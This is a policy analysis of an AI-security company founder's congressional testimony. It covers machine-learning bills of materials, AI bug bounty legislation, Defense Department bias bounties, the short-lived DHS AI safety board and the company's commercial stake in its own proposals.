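A standard format is of limited use if people leave most of its fields blank. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share them. The study used an open-source tool to generate an MLBOM for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, based on the model's public information. The tool scores each MLBOM out of 100 by how many of the expected fields it fills, with deductions if important ones are missing. The average score was 54, and no MLBOM reached 70.

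The score of 54 overstates how much the records disclose about the models, because every record got the full 20 points for required fields. These fields, such as the format version and a serial number, contain no information about how the model was built. The fields about a model's data, settings, limitations and risks were worth 30 points, and the records earned less than a fifth of those points on average. About 73 percent of the records included a licence, but only 39 percent named any dataset. Just 211 of the 97,940 records had a description with real content.

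The figure for datasets is the most worrying one for the invented bank. If the bank learned that someone had poisoned a public dataset, it usually couldn't tell from records like these whether its parent model had been trained on it. The score also counts fields regardless of whether their entries are true.

The study measures what publishers choose to disclose, so it doesn't show how good a company's internal records could be. Erfan and colleagues also describe a tool called AIBoMGen, which creates a signed MLBOM while a model is training and records the datasets, hashes and software environment. The bank could use something like it for its own part of the training, but it would still depend on what the publisher had written down about the public model it started from.

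## Bug bounties, startups and the company's own interest

Swanson's second request was meant to make open-source packages safer, whereas an MLBOM only shows a bank which ones it runs. In the written version, he asked for security rules for federal agencies that use or contribute to open-source AI software, and for a broader Senate Bill 3050 with a bug bounty "inclusive of all AI/ML assets".

The rules for agencies would have been fairly easy to impose, because DHS can already issue binding security directives to civilian agencies, though not to the Defense Department. But Swanson didn't say which practices he had in mind, which could have ranged from checking the signature on a download to reviewing every package by hand. He also wanted to govern how agencies contribute to open-source projects, but he didn't ask them to contribute more, though that might have helped the maintainers most.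 Nobody at the hearing asked about this part of the request, and in his reply to Representative Gimenez he said only that CISA could set "guidelines and recommendations".

### A bounty for models, not tools

The bounty in S. 3050, the *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023*, was much narrower than the one Swanson wanted. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the bill on 17 October 2023 with Chuck Schumer, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich. The bill limits the bounty to "foundational" models that the Defense Department is bringing into its operations. It defines foundational models as generative models trained on broad, unlabelled data that can do many different tasks with little further training.

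That definition covers a large language model but not a bank's fraud detector or a model registry, which stores models but isn't one. The flaw that Swanson described to the subcommittee was in a registry, so the programme he wanted to build on would not have covered it. It is also unclear whether "all AI/ML assets" meant everything the Defense Department used or everything anyone used.

Representative Lee asked Swanson how bounties would help with the foundation models going into the department. He answered by arguing for bounties on open-source machine learning software. He said a bounty gets outside researchers to focus on a particular target, and that most AI systems were built from these open-source tools, yet few people had looked at them and the big security companies weren't focusing on them. He didn't mention that S. 3050 left these tools out.

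It makes sense to look first at tools that many organisations use but few people have checked. Serious flaws in them are probably easy to find, and a bounty pays only for results.

Finding a flaw does not fix it, however. When Garbarino asked Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM about red-teaming at CISA, she said "the hard part is remediation", because it takes data scientists and engineers as well as security staff. Open-source software has the same problem, and the people who must solve it may be volunteers. A bounty usually pays the person who reports the flaw. The maintainer then has to reproduce it, write a fix that doesn't break other people's programs and release a new version, which every user has to install. Swanson told Lee that bounties would help find "vulnerabilities and remediations", but he did not ask for money for maintainers.

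Bounties for coding mistakes would also have done little against the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, which began with a compromised security scanner, not a flaw in LiteLLM's own code.

AI has since made flaws much easier to find. In June 2026 the subcommittee's new chairman, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, said that discovering a serious unknown flaw in widely used software had until recently taken skilled researchers months, and that the most advanced models were "collapsing that timeline", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). If he is right, maintainers will have many more reports to deal with, and money would do more good if spent on fixing flaws than on finding them.

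### From Rounds's bill to the defence act

Rounds had already proposed the bounty in July 2023 in a separate bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023* (2023). It gave the Defense Department 180 days to develop a programme for "foundational artificial intelligence products", which it didn't define. AIP's legislative tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023* (2023), lists no action after the bill's introduction. In October, S. 3050 replaced the products with models, which it defined, and made the duty to develop a programme "subject to the availability of appropriations".

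Congress then put almost the same provision into section 1542 of its annual defence act. The House passed the act on 14 December, two days after Swanson testified, and it became law on 22 December. Axios (2023) listed the bounty among the act's most notable AI provisions.

Swanson's testimony cannot have been the source of section 1542, since Rounds had proposed the bounty months earlier. The act doesn't include the expansion Swanson wanted, and section 1542 still covers only foundation models entering use at the Defense Department. He also made his request to a House homeland security subcommittee, although S. 3050 was before the Senate Armed Services Committee and the version that would become law was in a defence bill about to pass. He may not have known how far the proposal had got.

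Despite its title, "Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Programs", the law required the Defense Department to develop a bug bounty programme but not to run it. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), the department's chief AI officer had 180 days, until 19 June 2024, to develop the programme, if there was money for it. The officer then "may carry out" the programme, and had a year from enactment to brief Congress on relevant bounties and plans for them.

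It is unclear whether the office ran a bug bounty under section 1542. It did begin a similar exercise five weeks after the law took effect, but it had probably planned that exercise already, given the short gap. Its first "AI bias bounty" looked for unknown risks in large language models from 29 January to 27 February 2024, and a second was to follow, according to Akin Gump's *CDAO Launches First DOD AI Bias Bounty* (2024). Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that Craig Martell, the chief AI officer, said the results could "powerfully impact" the department's future AI policies.

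In a later pilot, more than 200 people tested a chatbot for medical advice and AI for summarising clinical notes. The department's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, also mentions a spring 2024 exercise that used a financial bounty. Vincent (2025) reported that the office was writing a playbook so other parts of the department could run such tests themselves.

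These exercises show that the department was willing to let outsiders test its models, but they looked for faults in the models' behaviour, such as a chatbot giving biased medical advice. Swanson had asked for people to look for flaws in the software used to build and store models. The office announced a more conventional bounty on the day of the House vote, in CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* (2023), but that bounty started with public websites.

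In 2026, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting, tracking and fixing AI flaws at the Defense Department in its draft of the next defence act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Unlike section 1542, the proposal covered repairs as well as discovery, but it too applied only to the Defense Department.

### A voice for startups

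Swanson's third request was for Congress and the agencies to "continue to enlist feedback and participation from technology startups", so that large companies would not dominate the discussion. His example, OpenAI, was an odd choice because by late 2023 it had no trouble getting attention in Washington.

Two other witnesses shared some of his concern. Moore, who worked for one of the largest technology companies, said AI was too important to leave to "a small group of large organizations", and that many of the best ideas came from smaller ones. Alex Stamos of SentinelOne wrote that too many discussions of regulation assumed a handful of large American companies would dominate AI. His Stanford students were already building models for their classes.

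The request for a voice is hard to object to, but it requires little of the government and guarantees startups nothing, since an agency can meet with them and ignore what they say. Startups would probably care more about the cost of complying with the rules, and here Swanson's requests conflict. A large company can assign a team to write MLBOMs, while a startup with five employees has to take someone off the product. Swanson wanted policies that wouldn't limit innovation to large manufacturers, yet he proposed no exemption or lighter version of the MLBOM for small firms.

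Garbarino gave Swanson a chance to make the request more concrete by asking what the mission of the planned DHS board on AI safety and security should be and which perspectives it should include. Swanson asked for the inventory of models and otherwise said only that the members needed to understand technically that AI differs from typical software. He didn't mention startups or open-source maintainers. The board also couldn't realistically have taken the inventory itself, because its official notice gave it the task of providing information, advice and recommendations (Department of Homeland Security, 2024). At most, it could have advised the government to take one.

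DHS announced the members of its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024. The more than 20 members included company executives, civil rights leaders, academics and policymakers, according to the release in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). The best-known came from the companies Swanson did not want to dominate. Morris (2024) named Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder* reported that IBM's chief executive also joined. Thropp (2024) listed Kathy Warden of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman among the members. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas chaired the board. Altman's seat gave a place to OpenAI, Swanson's own example of a startup,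 but did little for a small company selling security tools.

The board lasted less than a year. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. The dismissal letter, which Reuters saw, referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Nine days later, in a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" and urged the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified replacements. The Department of Homeland Security instead abolished the AI board and seven other advisory bodies, effective 7 March, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

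### What Protect AI sold

On the day of the hearing, Protect AI published a blog post that repeated Swanson's argument and then introduced the company's products. One product, Radar, created MLBOMs and checked models against a customer's policies. The post also introduced several free tools, including ModelScan, which examines model files. It ended with huntr, which took reports of flaws in open-source AI tools and which the company called the world's first bug bounty programme for AI.

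The MLBOM request matches Radar closely. Swanson wrote that organisations should "see, know, and manage" their AI risk, and the blog described the company's products as helping customers do that. The blog also promised "visibility and auditability" from Radar. Swanson told Representative Luttrell that bills of materials would bring both, though the official transcript has "audibility" instead of "auditability".

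The company's interest in bounties is less direct. A federal bounty for open-source AI tools would have covered the same kind of software as huntr. The government might have hired the company to run it, hired a competitor, or run it itself. In each case, more attention to flaws in these tools would have helped a company that sold protection against them.

Protect AI was itself a startup. Swanson ended his written statement by offering to propose "ideas and solutions" to the government, and said the company was ready to help.

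The members knew that Swanson ran an AI security company, and he mentioned its software to Luttrell, but he did not name Radar or huntr in his written statement. When he told Lee about the registry flaw, he said that "we" had found it through a bug bounty program, without saying that his company ran one. A listener could easily have missed that he was recommending something his own company did.

The favourable reading is that Swanson's expertise led to both the products and the requests. He had run machine learning businesses at large companies and came to think that organisations didn't know what was in their models. Someone who believes that might well start a company to fix the problem and also ask the government to act. He asked for a public standard, developed with NIST, which competitors could have used as easily as Protect AI. People with no stake in Radar wanted similar things. Rounds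 proposed bounties before Swanson testified, and the G7 cybersecurity agencies later listed the contents of an MLBOM.

The other witnesses also gave advice that suited their employers. Stamos praised the use of AI in cyber defence, which SentinelOne sells, and named the company's product in a footnote. Timothy O'Neill wanted CISA to focus more on recovering from attacks, and said Hitachi Vantara helps companies do this.

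The unfavourable reading depends on the word "require". Swanson went further than the other witnesses by asking for a law that would oblige organisations to have something his company sold. The blog described Radar as doing much of the work he wanted to make compulsory. It also warned that more regulation was "imminent" and that organisations "must start preparing now". Such warnings are ordinary marketing, but Swanson had asked Congress for the regulation that morning.

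Both readings are partly right. Swanson had a commercial interest, but the later evidence on federal inventories and public model records mostly supports his claim that organisations know little about their models. However, the legal duty was the part of the proposal he had done least to justify, and it would have helped his company's sales most. No member asked him whether one of the free tools that already produced bills of materials would satisfy the requirement.

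### Closed meetings, written questions and a sale

Protect AI already had some access to the government. CISA exchanges information with companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and was planning an AI branch of it. Garbarino asked how Swanson shared information with the agency and how best to structure the new group. Swanson said his company attended events with MITRE, NIST and CISA under Chatham House rules, which let those present use what they hear but not say who said it. He said the company shared attackers' techniques, working exploits and scripts at these events. He wanted more such sharing, including among security companies, but didn't describe a structure for the group.

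There are good reasons to keep exploits out of public view, but outsiders then cannot see whether a company also uses such meetings to argue for rules that suit its products. The meetings also show that Swanson's request to "continue" listening to startups was partly a request to keep an arrangement that benefited his own company.

In a written question close to Swanson's second request, Garbarino asked how CISA should help infrastructure operators guard against malicious use of small and open-source models, and whether the agency had the staff and money for it. He also asked how government and industry could keep security frameworks up to date as AI changed. Swanson had not answered when the House Committee on Homeland Security printed the record, which contains nothing from him on whether CISA could have done what he requested. He may have replied later.

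In 2025, the startup agreed to join Palo Alto Networks, a large security company. That May, Wendi Whitmore told the same House committee that her company served more than 70,000 organisations and had announced its "intention to acquire ProtectAI, an early innovator in this space" (Whitmore, 2025, *Innovation Nation*). Swanson had told Lee that the big security companies weren't focusing on machine learning's open-source components. The planned purchase suggests that at least one of them had come to see a market in AI security, as he had expected.

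Whitmore's approach to securing AI was to "discover, assess and protect", which is close to Swanson's "see, know, and manage". Both started with finding out what AI an organisation has. But her ten policy recommendations didn't include an MLBOM or bug bounties. The closest recommendation was to "promote" secure AI by design, including the integrity of data in AI supply chains.

### The subcommittee returns to AI

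The subcommittee held another hearing on AI and cybersecurity in the first week of June 2026. By then, Garbarino chaired the full committee. The committee's summary doesn't mention bills of materials, bug bounties or a voice for startups. Members asked mostly about the use of advanced models for attack and defence, competition with China, and help for state and local governments.

Some of Swanson's concerns came up in other forms. Jack Cable, co-founder and chief executive of Corridor Security, testified that many weaknesses in state, local and infrastructure networks came from flaws in the software they used, and that the software's makers should use advanced AI models to make their products more secure. This was closer to CISA's Secure by Design than to Swanson's proposal, because it put the work on suppliers rather than their customers.

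Cable also said that companies used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, because they performed best and there were no American equivalents at the frontier. In April, Garbarino had opened a joint investigation into the security risks of adopting Chinese models. To measure that adoption, investigators would need to know which American systems were built on those models, including systems whose suppliers had adapted and renamed the models. An accurate MLBOM would list the original model as the parent model.
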